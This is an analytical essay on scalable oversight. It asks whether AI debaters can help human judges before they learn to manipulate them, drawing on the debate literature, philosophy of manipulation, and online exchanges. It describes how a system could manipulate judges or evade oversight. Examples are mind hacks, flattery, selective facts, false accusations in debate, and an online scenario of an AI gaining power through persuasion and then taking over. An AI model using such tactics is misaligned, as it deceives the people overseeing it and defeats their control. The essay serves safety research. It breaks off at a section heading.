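# Is there a capability band where AI persuasion is useful but not manipulative?

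## Oversight by argument and the proposed capability band

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people, or weaker AI models standing in for them, can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Several proposals make the supervisor a judge. An AI system argues for an answer, or two systems argue against each other, and the judge decides whom to believe. During training, that decision is also the reward, so the system learns to argue in whatever way wins. This works well as long as good reasons win. A sufficiently able system might find other ways to win, and that worry leads to the idea of a capability band, a range of ability in which AI systems argue well enough to improve a judge's answers but do not yet win by manipulation.

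### Why people cannot simply check the answers

Much of the training that makes AI systems helpful relies on people choosing which outputs they prefer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the limits of this approach using three kinds of task. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. In the third kind, people cannot tell good from bad even when they see the finished answer. If AlphaZero, which plays Go far better than any human, proposes a move, only a player of roughly its own strength can judge it.

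*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes fairly ordinary obstacles. The first is bias, since direct questions tend to get fast, intuitive answers. People also lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions draw on more specialities than any one person has. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system, require more reasoning than a person can do. Sometimes the right answer depends on a particular community's customs, which an outsider may not know.

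A system trained on such judgments gets the same reward for a true answer as for a false one that the judge fails to catch. The system need not intend to deceive, and as Irving and Askell point out, it may have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best.

Argument might help oversight because following a line of reasoning is easier than coming up with it. A person who would never have found the flaw in a plan can often see it once someone points to it. But the judge needs something to check. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge has not, their arguments won't help the judge decide whether it landed heads or tails.

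### The same question in a debate and in a consultancy

In the debate protocol of Irving and colleagues, two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. After training, nobody has to run the debate, since the system can just give its opening answer.

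Their example is a person asking where to go on vacation. The first debater says Alaska and the second says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way. The first debater then objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now prefers Alaska. The second debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first debater has no answer, and Bali wins.

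The judge would have felt ready to decide at several points, and after the passport objection would have decided wrongly. The exchange therefore runs until a debater has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, however confident the judge already feels. The debate also skips most of the considerations about Alaska and Bali, such as the cost, the flight and the beaches. The argument for allowing this is that a strong debater with a better objection would have used it, so the judge can learn something about the unexplored lines of argument from one well-fought line. This argument assumes that the debaters are good and fairly evenly matched. It also depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to establish by experiment.

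Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent. The judge can usually ask it questions. In experiments, the consultant may have to defend a wrong answer so that researchers can see whether the judge notices.

Suppose the consultant has to argue for Alaska. It can truthfully say that the passport will be late by the ordinary route and that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer. A judge who has never heard of expedited service and doesn't think about the date ends up in Alaska in January. In one of the alternative debates that Irving and Askell sketch, the opponent answers the summer point by remarking that it is January, but a consultancy has no opponent to do this. If the consultant had argued for Bali, the judge would have found the case about as convincing and had a good vacation.

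### What counts as persuasion and what counts as manipulation

The Alaska consultant told no lies, but it arguably didn't persuade the judge fairly. Philosophers have tried to distinguish fair persuasion from manipulation.

Persuasion is easier to define than manipulation. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses "persuasion" narrowly, to mean changing someone's mind by "giving reasons he or she can reflect on and evaluate". *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition for AI systems. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape or reinforce a belief, preference or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Under both definitions, the listener can examine the reasons or evidence and remains free to reject them.

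There is no comparable agreement about manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing the target's reason, as trickery, or as pressure, such as nagging and emotional blackmail. Some philosophers doubt that any definition covers all the cases.

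Noggle (1996) gives an influential trickery account of manipulation in *Manipulative Actions*. In his view, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. Manipulating people means trying to make their states of mind "fall short of these ideals". Susser and colleagues disagree. They think what distinguishes manipulation is that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it.

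Susser and colleagues illustrate this with two stories about martinis. In the first, your friends parade fine martinis in front of you although you shouldn't drink. They make you want something you have no good reason to want, but Susser and colleagues say this is not manipulation because your friends do it openly. In the second, other friends know that you plan to spend the evening drinking and that you worry about your weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation because the influence is covert, even though the articles are accurate and the decision is better by your own standards.

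For someone who supervises an AI system, Noggle's standard seems more accurate at first, because the supervisor wants correct verdicts. Hiddenness is also hard to apply, since the judge of a debate knows that both sides are trying to win, though why a particular sentence worked may stay hidden. But the second martini story shows a problem that a focus on mistakes would miss. A system could lead a judge to a true answer by a method that would have worked just as well for a false one. The verdict would be correct but useless as a check on the system.

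Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent, and an AI system may have nothing that can properly be called intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out variations of a website and keeps whichever ones make users do more of some target behaviour. It could easily end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, is to define manipulation by the influencer's lack of care about whether the method shows the target any reasons. That definition fits training against a judge well, because the reward depends on the verdict and not on how the system obtained it.

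El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs as those likely to change someone's mind "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making or their autonomy in it. The definition doesn't require intent. This seems right for oversight, since a wrong verdict does the same damage whether or not the system meant to cause it. A workable short definition of manipulation is changing a belief or choice by deceiving the listener or bypassing their reasoning.

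### Selected facts, floods of facts and flattery

Definitions like these work well for extreme cases, but El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice" for cases in between. Their example is a fitness coach who gives a client solid evidence about the health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Arguments from AI systems can be mixed in the same way.

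The Alaska consultant is a case of true but selective evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can become manipulative, because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. But every argument leaves facts out, and even an honest debater with room for only five sentences has to omit nearly all of them. Avoiding selection doesn't always make sense as a goal, either. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate and has to say one of them first, though some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when they hear the survival rate. The important question seems to be whether the missing facts would have changed the verdict. The judge can't easily tell, but an opponent might know and has good reason to point it out.

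Too many facts can be as much of a problem as too few. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a study with more than 42,000 UK participants in which models that packed more facts into their answers were better at changing people's political attitudes. This is reassuring only if listeners have time to check the facts. A listener who hears twenty claims in a minute may simply be impressed by the number, and would be equally impressed if five of them were false.

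Difficult arguments raise a similar problem. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, an argument in technical language that the audience cannot understand is not rational persuasion, even when it appeals to reason, and veers into disguised manipulation. This matters for oversight because the systems that most need supervising will often make arguments the judge cannot follow. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters can break such arguments into steps small enough to check. A judge who doesn't know what a "free functor" is can still see whether a statement about one follows from three premises that both sides accept. They expect this to leave readers uneasy, and it probably should, because the judge relies on the opponent to notice if one of those premises is subtly wrong.

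Flattery is different because it can accompany a sound argument. Suppose the system tells the judge that only a careful reader would notice the next point, and the point is a good one. The judge gets real reasons and reaches the right answer. El-Sayed and colleagues rate trust and rapport, which flattery helps build, as an intermediate risk of harm because they make people more receptive to both good and bad arguments. If judges prefer the flattering version, training on their verdicts rewards the compliment along with the reasoning, and the system may later use compliments to win with arguments that would otherwise lose. Raters may not notice this, since El-Sayed and colleagues warn that much manipulation works below awareness and that raters may even score it favourably.

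Asking whether a message would still have convinced the judge if its answer had been false or its reasoning broken is more practical than sorting sentences into persuasive and manipulative ones, which is unlikely to give a usable boundary. Experimenters can test this when they know the answer and the judge does not, by having equally capable systems argue for true and for false answers and comparing how often each side wins. The comparison shows whether truth is still an advantage, though not which sentence manipulated the judge.

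### The hypothesis

For a given judge, kind of question and protocol, the *lower limit* is the capability at which the judge starts to do better with the system's arguments than without them. Below it, the system lacks information that would help the judge or cannot explain it. The *upper limit* is the capability at which messages no longer need to be true or well reasoned to win. The hypothesis is that a system reaches the lower limit first as it becomes more capable, and that oversight by argument is useful and safe in the capability band between the two limits.

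The band can be defined numerically for a debate between one right and one wrong answer. Let *a*₀ be the judge's accuracy alone and *a*(*c*) the judge's accuracy after hearing two debaters of capability *c*. The lower limit is the smallest *c* at which *a*(*c*) is greater than *a*₀. At the upper limit, defending the right answer no longer gives a debater an advantage, so *a*(*c*) has fallen to 50%. Suppose the judge alone is right 60% of the time, good debaters raise this to 80%, and still stronger debaters lower it again as the side defending the wrong answer learns other ways to win. When accuracy falls back to 60%, the side defending the right answer still has an advantage, but the judge would do equally well without listening. The benefit can therefore end before the upper limit, and the decline may be gradual enough that no single capability level looks like a boundary.

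No single paper states this hypothesis in full. It combines assumptions from several authors, some about how judges behave and some about the order in which AI systems acquire their abilities. However, Irving and colleagues, who invented debate as an oversight method, conjecture that the best possible play yields honest information far beyond the judge's own capabilities, provided that the judge is good enough. If they are right, and people are good enough judges, the band has no upper limit.

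In Irving and Askell's model, debate makes strong judges more accurate and magnifies the biases of weak ones, with a threshold of judging ability somewhere in between. They call this model "only intuition" and add that the threshold could differ widely from question to question. The model varies the judge's ability and assumes the strongest possible debaters, whereas the capability band holds the judge fixed and varies the debaters. The band matters most if human judges turn out to fall below the threshold, because moderately capable debaters might still help a judge whom the strongest ones would exploit.

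A single capability scale is a simplification, because a system can be far above people in mathematics and close to them in persuasion. AlphaZero, for example, is far above every human at Go but cannot write a sentence. The lower limit of the band depends mostly on knowing the subject, with enough skill at explaining to make it understood, while the upper limit depends mostly on skill at persuading people. The hypothesis requires the first ability to arrive well before the second. Current systems may already be better than average persuaders. Simon cites a recent preprint in which chatbots outdid experienced campaigners at getting people to give money. But that experiment was about fundraising, so it is weak evidence about whether a system could persuade a careful judge to accept a false answer.

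### Existence, width and holding

The hypothesis combines three claims, and evidence can count for one of them without supporting the others.

*Existence* is the claim that the lower limit comes before the upper one for some realistic judge and some useful kind of question. It would be false if any system able to teach a judge something new could also talk that judge into nearly anything. Experiments on questions with known answers and research on how easily people's judgment can be swayed both bear directly on this claim.

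*Width* is the claim that the band extends to work that matters. A band that covered only quiz questions would be of little use. Irving and Askell expect advanced systems to take on hiring, medicine, scientific analysis and public policy, where people most need help with checking. Better judges should widen the band by raising its upper limit. Irving and Askell point to research on forecasting, where brief training in probability improved people's predictions even a year or two later, and suggest similarly looking for "superjudges."

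*Holding* is the claim that developers can keep a system inside the band. Training favours whatever wins, so a system that at first wins with good reasons may drift past the upper limit without anyone intending it. To prevent this, developers need either a way to restrain how hard they select for winning or a reliable warning that the system is near the upper limit. Such a warning is difficult to get because nobody has an answer key for the questions where people most need help. Irving and Askell note that without an independent source of truth, there is no way to measure whether a debate reached the correct answer. The judge's confidence is no substitute, because a judge whom the system has manipulated will also feel convinced.

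## The case that useful argument comes before manipulation

A proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, gives a direct reason to expect a capability band. In Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, as she calls it, an AI system learns what a person wants by asking questions. The system writes each question in a formal language and explains it in ordinary words. The person decides whether the explanation is fair and then answers the question if possible. Kosoy's first worry is that a question could itself be an attack on the person who reads it. Her key assumption is that finding some useful question takes much less optimization power than finding a malicious one.

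### Useful messages take less searching

Optimization power here means roughly how many possibilities a system searches. Suppose one in a hundred ordinary questions is useful and one in a billion is malicious. A system that searches a thousand questions will find about ten useful ones and has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a malicious one. A system that searches ten billion will find about ten malicious ones, and it will choose one of them if they score best. Kosoy therefore wants to limit the search with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring ordinary outputs. If her assumption holds, some setting of the limit is both safe and useful.

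Kosoy uses the same reasoning in a proposal for debate. The danger there is a statement that stops the judge from reasoning at all, so that arguments and counterarguments no longer matter. She calls such statements "Lovecraftian" and doubts that people could design one in the foreseeable future, whereas they have some hope of working out how to make AI safe. If making AI safe were the harder task, she argues, the situation would be hopeless anyway. She also finds it hard to imagine people producing, even on purpose, a bad plan for AI safety that could survive every objection from a good opponent.

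This argument is fairly convincing for Lovecraftian statements and much less so for milder manipulation. Compliments and one-sided selections of facts take hardly any searching to find, because they are already common in a base distribution of human messages. *An AI alignment research agenda based on asymmetric debate* runs into this problem. Its goal is a system that performs like the top 10–20% of well-meaning people, only faster and on a larger scale, but its author admits that the top 1% of human solutions to a coding task might have ranked that high by gaming the test.

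Ordinary training also gives some reason for doubt. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls it well documented that training on human ratings can reward models for misleading their raters. Those models didn't need Lovecraftian statements to mislead people. The gap that matters in practice may be between helpful messages and slightly misleading ones, and Kosoy's argument gives little reason to think this gap is large.

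Experimenters could measure part of it by having a model write many arguments about questions with known answers, showing a judge the most convincing of ten, then of a hundred, then of a thousand, and tracking how often the judge is right. A long rise in accuracy before any fall would support Kosoy, while an early fall would count against her, at least for that judge and kind of question. The experiment couldn't rule out a fall in accuracy just beyond the largest search tried.

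### Short statements and an opponent who can object

Irving and colleagues accept that a strong enough misaligned system may be able to talk a person into doing something dangerous through text alone, which they call a "mind hack". But they think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough. If a debate's rules keep statements short, a debater needs many of them to hack the judge, and the opponent, who speaks in between, can win by pointing out the attempt.

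As the limit on length suggests, how easily a system can manipulate people depends on what it may say and to whom. *Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform* calls the claim that superintelligent systems could manipulate humans a "leaky abstraction" because it doesn't specify which humans are involved or what restrictions apply to the arguments. William_S makes a similar point in a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). If a system may output only single steps of a mathematical proof, and people judge each step without seeing the others, William_S wouldn't expect the system to learn to exploit them. A harder theorem needs more steps, but the steps don't have to get harder. William_S is unsure whether arguments on other subjects can be split up this way.

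The opponent has to notice the manipulation and then get the judge to care. Developers can make it easier to notice by using the same model for both sides, so that neither debater is much stronger. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. A debater who knows exactly what the opponent is doing may still fail to persuade a judge who has stopped listening.

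A debater can also win without hacking the judge, by using a false argument whose flaw neither side can find with a feasible amount of computation. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* has to assume that the protocol avoids these "obfuscated arguments".

*My brush with superhuman persuasion* offers anecdotal evidence that opponents can counter persuasion. Its author describes being lobbied by people with opposing stakes in a decision. The harder one side pushed, the harder the other side worked to push back, and the author concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic". A commenter objected that the persuasion consisted of things like cat pictures and a $10 bribe, and that only an offer of $4,000 to charity was a real inducement. A better test would train one debater to manipulate, give it an honest opponent of equal ability, and check whether the opponent's warnings bring the judge's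 accuracy back up.

### Early warnings and the "uneasy dichotomy"

Irving and colleagues also hope that the first successful hacks will be detectable while they are still harmless. For example, a debater that is learning to hack the judge might start to win every time it speaks first. To recognize this, developers would need to know how much speaking order normally matters. In their experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in an image, and the honest one won 87.4% of the time when it went first and 90.4% when it went second. With a difference that small, developers would easily notice if whoever spoke first suddenly started to win nearly every debate. But comparing win rates by speaking order wouldn't reveal a slow rise in manipulation that helped the first and second speakers equally.

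Irving and colleagues note a more serious exception, in which the first successful hack frees a misaligned system. The developers then get no second case to learn from. This early-warning argument is therefore weaker for a system that waits until it can succeed than for one that tries manipulation clumsily during training.

The authors have another reservation, which they call an "uneasy dichotomy". Debate is safer if the agents stay honest throughout training, or if it works well enough to correct an agent that suddenly stops being honest. But if the agents are safe only because they have always been honest, the protocol probably can't cope with a large change in their behaviour.

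They describe how this could happen during training. Two agents learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lies any more, they forget how to point out lies. Then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions sometimes prevents such cycles, but Irving and colleagues don't consider it a guarantee. The asymmetric debate agenda reports a small tic-tac-toe experiment in which training against the strongest earlier opponent was the most stable of three methods.

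So a long record of honest debates is weak evidence that opponents would expose manipulation. Developers would learn more by occasionally adding a manipulative debater to training and checking whether its opponent still catches the manipulation.

### How the judge's threshold fits with the band

Opponents can help only if the judge responds to good objections, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* distinguishes strong judges from weak ones on this basis. If a biased judge is willing to adjust once someone points out the bias, the debates could end up unbiased. But if the judge likes hearing the bias confirmed, debaters learn that confirming it wins, and the debates could end up even more biased.

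Majority voting can also magnify either good or bad judgment, as Irving and Askell mention in discussing teams of judges. The effect depends on whether each judge is right more than half the time. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time.

Irving and colleagues have a theoretical reason to expect a threshold for debate. They replace the human judge with a fast computer algorithm and prove that, with the best possible play, debate can solve every problem in a class called PSPACE. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, which is far beyond what the judge could work out alone. They infer that above some level of judging ability, what debate can do in practice is limited only by the debaters' capacity.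 The proof doesn't show whether people are above that level.

Their experiment with digits gives a small example. The judge, an image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random. When two debaters each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing the six pixels, the side with the true answer won 88.9% of the time. The debaters had full access to the judge when searching for moves, so they could look for its mistakes and exploit them. The lies that worked were mostly about a few digits, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. A judge can apparently be good enough for most questions and still make mistakes that a liar can exploit. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, which makes this an easier case than debates in words.

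The threshold concerns the judge's ability, and the capability band concerns the debaters'. These invented figures combine the two by showing how often three judges give the right answer:

| Judge | Alone | With moderately capable debaters | With the strongest debaters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above the threshold | 70% | 85% | 97% |
| Below the threshold, with a band | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Below the threshold, without a band | 60% | 55% | 45% |

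A judge above the threshold never reaches an upper limit, so the debaters don't need to be kept weak. Both judges below it do badly with the strongest debaters, but only one gets help from moderate ones. The threshold model assumes that debaters are as strong as possible, so it can't be used to tell these two judges apart. It can explain why an upper limit might exist, but we need something like Kosoy's assumption to show that useful argument comes first.

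Irving and Askell propose finding out where people stand through debates between human experts, in which one expert has to lie and a layperson judges. They want practised debaters because honesty might win when debaters are picked at random but lose once people have learned to lie well. In one of their informal trials, on theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't realise what the judge was thinking and so failed to correct an easy mistake. A single experiment would have to vary the skill of both the debaters and the judges to locate the band as well as the threshold.

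### Why mathematics might come before persuasion

People who discuss AI online have made an evolutionary argument for the same order. For a very long time, the ability to persuade others and to resist persuasion has affected how many children people have, so selection has probably made people good at both. There was no comparable pressure to prove theorems, so human mathematicians should be easier to overtake than human persuaders. On this view, superhuman mathematics and programming should arrive long before superhuman persuasion.

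*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) points out that people have also deliberately practised and refined persuasion since antiquity, and Aristotle's *Rhetoric* dates from the 4th century BC. Another argument from the same online discussions is that there may be a low limit to how persuasive anyone can become. Skill at chess or mathematics can keep growing because the rules are clear and the feedback is good, but audiences are unpredictable and resist people who try to manipulate them. On this account, once salespeople are reasonably competent, their success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts.

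The prediction about mathematics looks good. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a major open problem in optimization. The disproof passed the proof checker Lean, and the optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts describes the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, using a research system that ran an Anthropic model. That proof also has a Lean certificate, as Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026).

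The prediction about persuasion is less certain. One person who made the evolutionary argument doubted the prediction because language models could already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court and comments for a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Someone replied that these settings reward careful reasoning, which is a different skill from raw persuasion. If that's right, systems could become good at reasoned argument before they acquire the skills of a cult leader, which would support the case for the band.

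Oversight by argument could upset this order, though, because training against a judge gives the system a verdict after every debate. Slow feedback is one reason to expect slow progress in persuasion, and this training removes the delay.

A proof that Lean can check also doesn't need a human judge, so progress in mathematics comes where oversight by argument is least necessary. Evidence from medicine or public policy would be more relevant. Researchers could track successive models to see whether they come to know more than experts about such subjects before they can persuade careful judges to accept false answers.

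### How long the band would need to last

Ngo expects debate to fail eventually, but hopes people will first use it to find a more scalable way of aligning AI systems. He says he has no strong intuitions about whether this hope is justified. If it is, the capability band doesn't have to extend to the most capable systems.

He gives some reasons why a fairly modest system might be enough. Most of the value of a major scientific advance lies in its high-level ideas, so a system that only answers questions could contribute a lot, including to safety research. To prevent the worst outcomes, judges only need to recognise a catastrophic plan when an opponent points out what is wrong with it, which should be much easier than getting every subtle question right.

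Ngo is also somewhat encouraged by the history of human reasoning, which suggests that argument can lead towards the truth even when the incentives favour winning. He finds it plausible that, as the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier argue, people evolved explicit reasoning largely to convince others and to assess others' arguments. This helps explain why people are so often overconfident in their own claims, yet the same ability has allowed them to do complex science.

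The same history is also a reason for caution, since by Ngo's own rough account, people debated for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, and knowledge grew quickly only once they also began to test predictions. He therefore suggests letting debaters make empirical predictions. This would also let researchers check whether the band covers useful work, because judges could choose between competing research proposals after a debate, and later experiments would show how often they had chosen well.

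## The case against the band

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted nearly the opposite order. He expected AI systems to become better than any human at persuasion long before they overtook people in general intelligence. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported Altman's post the following week, along with his warning that this could lead to "some very strange outcomes". If Altman is right, the systems that most need supervising will already be better than any human at persuading the people who judge them.

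The band could also fail if judges have weaknesses that an honest opponent can't counter, or if capability doesn't determine whether a system manipulates. In the second case, keeping a system moderately capable wouldn't keep it honest.

### Persuasion might come first

Altman's one-sentence post gave no reasons. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, makes a fuller case. Linch's definition of persuasion includes lies, true but misleading facts, appeals to emotion, and changing what people think everyone else believes. To be superhuman at it, an AI system wouldn't have to hypnotise anyone, but it would have to be clearly better than the best people, for example a better politician than Bill Clinton or a better diplomat than Zhou Enlai.

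Part of Kosoy's argument doesn't apply under this definition. She expects useful messages to be much easier to find than statements that stop a judge from reasoning, but a talented politician persuades people without such statements.

Linch estimates that by mid-2026, AI systems were more persuasive than professionals but less persuasive than the very best people in short laboratory conversations. In the wider world, Linch puts them between ordinary people and professionals. Linch thinks they are reasonably likely to overtake the best people soon, and considers superhuman manipulation a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the basic worry that an AI system not yet able to act in the world on its own could convince people to act for it.

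Some people in online discussions argue that slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough for an AI system to gain power. They imagine several talented people becoming attached to a system that is likeable but not necessarily clever. These people trust each other because they all trust the system. They introduce it to a politician, improve its abilities and discredit its critics. The system could also support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who make progress. Someone asked what it would do with this power if it still needed people to keep civilisation running. The answer was that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the building of robots, and take over once it no longer needed people.

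If such a system is possible, it could persuade its judges before it knew enough to teach them anything. It would pass the band's upper limit without reaching the lower one. In its strongest form, this objection challenges whether the band exists.

Trust could have the same effect as persuasive skill. The online essay *powerful misaligned ais may be extremely persuasive* describes a hypothetical busy politician whose AI system claims that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The politician once ignored the system's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The system also summarises the politician's documents, and when asked for evidence against its claim, it gives the weakest counterarguments. The politician has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than the system's many earlier surprising claims that turned out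 to be true.

On this account, the limits of the band are linked, because being useful would itself bring the upper limit closer. Each time a system helps its judge, the judge has more reason to believe it next time, including when it is wrong or lying.

### How much of the reversal survives

Altman's forecast is weaker evidence against the band than it first appears, because he compared persuasion with general intelligence. A system can help a judge long before it is better than people at everything, as long as it knows something relevant that the judge doesn't and can explain it.

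Superhuman persuasion also needn't be manipulative. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them the evidence. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who treated all 203 committee seats in the US Senate as possible trades, worked out which senators would prefer to swap, and gained influence by arranging the deals. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but the deals were good for them. An AI system could search far more deals than Johnson could, and would be superhumanly persuasive without deceiving anyone.

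Binder doesn't find this entirely reassuring, since a series of deals that are good for each person could still leave the AI system with far too much power. Similarly, if a debater truthfully offers the judge something valuable in return for a favourable verdict, the judge has a good reason to accept but no reason to think the debater's answer is correct. The rules of a debate would have to exclude such offers.

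In a note added after most of the article was written, Linch says superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. This change favors the band, because a system that can do AI research by itself presumably has a lot to teach its judges.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that the persuasion seen in laboratories has hardly appeared in real life. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied.

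A four-point polling error has many possible causes, so the election is weak evidence either way. More seriously, Tadepalli's explanation for the gap doesn't help judges. He thinks AI systems do well in experiments because the participants volunteer their attention, read long messages full of information, and treat the system as a trusted source. Voters can ignore a text message, but a judge's job is to read the arguments, so the laboratory results are probably the better guide for oversight.

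Debate offers a partial answer to the argument from trust. If both debaters are copies of the same model, they have the same record, and the judge has no reason to trust the liar more. The essay about the politician mentions debate as a hope but says people may not always bother with it, since those who stop to question a very competent adviser may lose out to those who don't. A commenter thought this was a problem of people deferring to competent advisers and had little to do with persuasion. The commenter pointed out that human technical advisers are often biased too, and that democracies have survived them.

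This objection gives little reason to think that there is no band anywhere, but it gives stronger reason to think that the band is narrow. A judge who reads a short debate about one question is in a much stronger position than an official who has relied on the same system for a year, and a lot of valuable work involves reliance more like the official's.

### Flaws that an opponent cannot fix

Even if persuasion comes late, the band might be narrow because people's minds have flaws that make warnings useless. Wei Dai, who has written about AI safety, raised this possibility in a 2019 online exchange with the AI researcher Michael Cohen.

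Cohen proposed confining an AI system by having it talk to one person in a sealed room, where opening the door ends the session. Its only objective is the reward it receives before then, so it has no incentive to seek power outside the room, but it does have an incentive to manipulate the person who gives the reward. Cohen also suggested putting two copies of the system in the room with opposite rewards, which would make the session a kind of debate.

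Dai suggested that a debater about to lose could tell the judge that its opponent was attempting a mind hack, and that reading more of the opponent's messages would be dangerous. The judge could ask the accuser to explain, but the accuser might make up a story and include a mind hack of its own. Asking the opponent for its side would be just as risky, because the accusation might be true.

Cohen suggested that when one debater accuses the other of mind hacking, the judge should stop reading the accused debater's messages and toss coins to give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. At those odds, a debater with a good case has no reason to make a false accusation. Dai replied that the rule would make mind hacking a mostly winning strategy, since a debater who attempts it wins 75% of the time even when caught. The debaters might race to hack the judge first.

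A different percentage wouldn't solve the problem. A debater with a hopeless case gains by making a false accusation if accusers have any chance of winning, and by attempting a hack if that chance is below 100%. The rule gives accusers the same chance whether the accusation is true or false, so the judge still needs a way to tell which it is.

Cohen next proposed requiring the accuser to expose the hack in words while the judge keeps listening to both sides. This works if mystifying the judge is harder than exposing the attempt, which Cohen took Irving and colleagues to be claiming.

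Dai pointed out that the assumption rules out a large class of possible flaws in the judge, and compared them to a buffer overflow in a computer's networking software. The buggy software sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an incoming message but doesn't check the message's length. If the message is too long, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker can write that part so that the computer runs it as instructions. The attacker takes control while the computer is still receiving the message, before it reaches other software that might have recognised it as a fake.

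If people have a flaw like that, an opponent's warning comes too late. Dai couldn't find any argument in the debate paper that people don't have one, and Cohen said he had little to add. Irving and colleagues' case for short statements assumes that one such statement can't hack a person, which is roughly the assumption Dai was questioning.

The flaw might also be fairly ordinary. Dai worried less about hypnosis than about a system that talks the judge into a world view in which the system deserves generous rewards. An opponent could object to the world view, but a judge who has already adopted it may have learned to discount that objection. Dai also raised the possibility of a series of answers that feel so insightful that the judge keeps asking for more. He thought that if sessions and answers are long enough, there is a more than 90% chance that the system's best way to get reward is hypnosis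 or something like these tactics.

### Limits on what the judge reads

The comparison with computers is imperfect because people are harder to practise on. An attacker can practise on an identical copy of the target computer until the attack works, but people differ from each other, and the same person reacts differently on different days. Nobody knows how much protection this gives. It gives none when the judge is an AI model standing in for a person, because developers can copy the model exactly and a debater in training may face it millions of times.

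Dai agreed that limiting the number and length of answers could make the system safer. Cohen proposed dividing the room in two, with one person talking to the system while an observer watches that person for signs of hypnosis and can only end the session. Nobody has to refute the hack, but the observer has to be able to see its effects, and someone who has come to believe in a new world view may look perfectly normal.

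There is some evidence that message length matters. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which elite human debaters roughly matched AI systems at changing people's minds, but only after the debaters were coached and the AI systems were limited to equally short messages. Because both changes were made together, we can't tell how much of the AI systems' advantage came from length. The experiment also concerned ordinary persuasion. A message that exploits a flaw in human thinking, as a buffer overflow exploits a flaw in software, might be short, if such a message exists.

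Limits like these protect the judge, but they may also exclude much of the work people need help with. A mathematical argument may break into short steps that a judge can check one at a time, but a question about public policy may need a long exchange in which the judge gradually learns the subject. Dai was most worried about that kind of session. The objection is therefore mainly that the band may be narrow.

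The argument would show that the band doesn't exist only if these flaws were so easy to find that even a system with nothing useful to say could find them. There is some reason to doubt this, because people regularly listen to salespeople, lawyers and politicians, and most go on reasoning more or less as before.

### Selection pressure might matter more than capability

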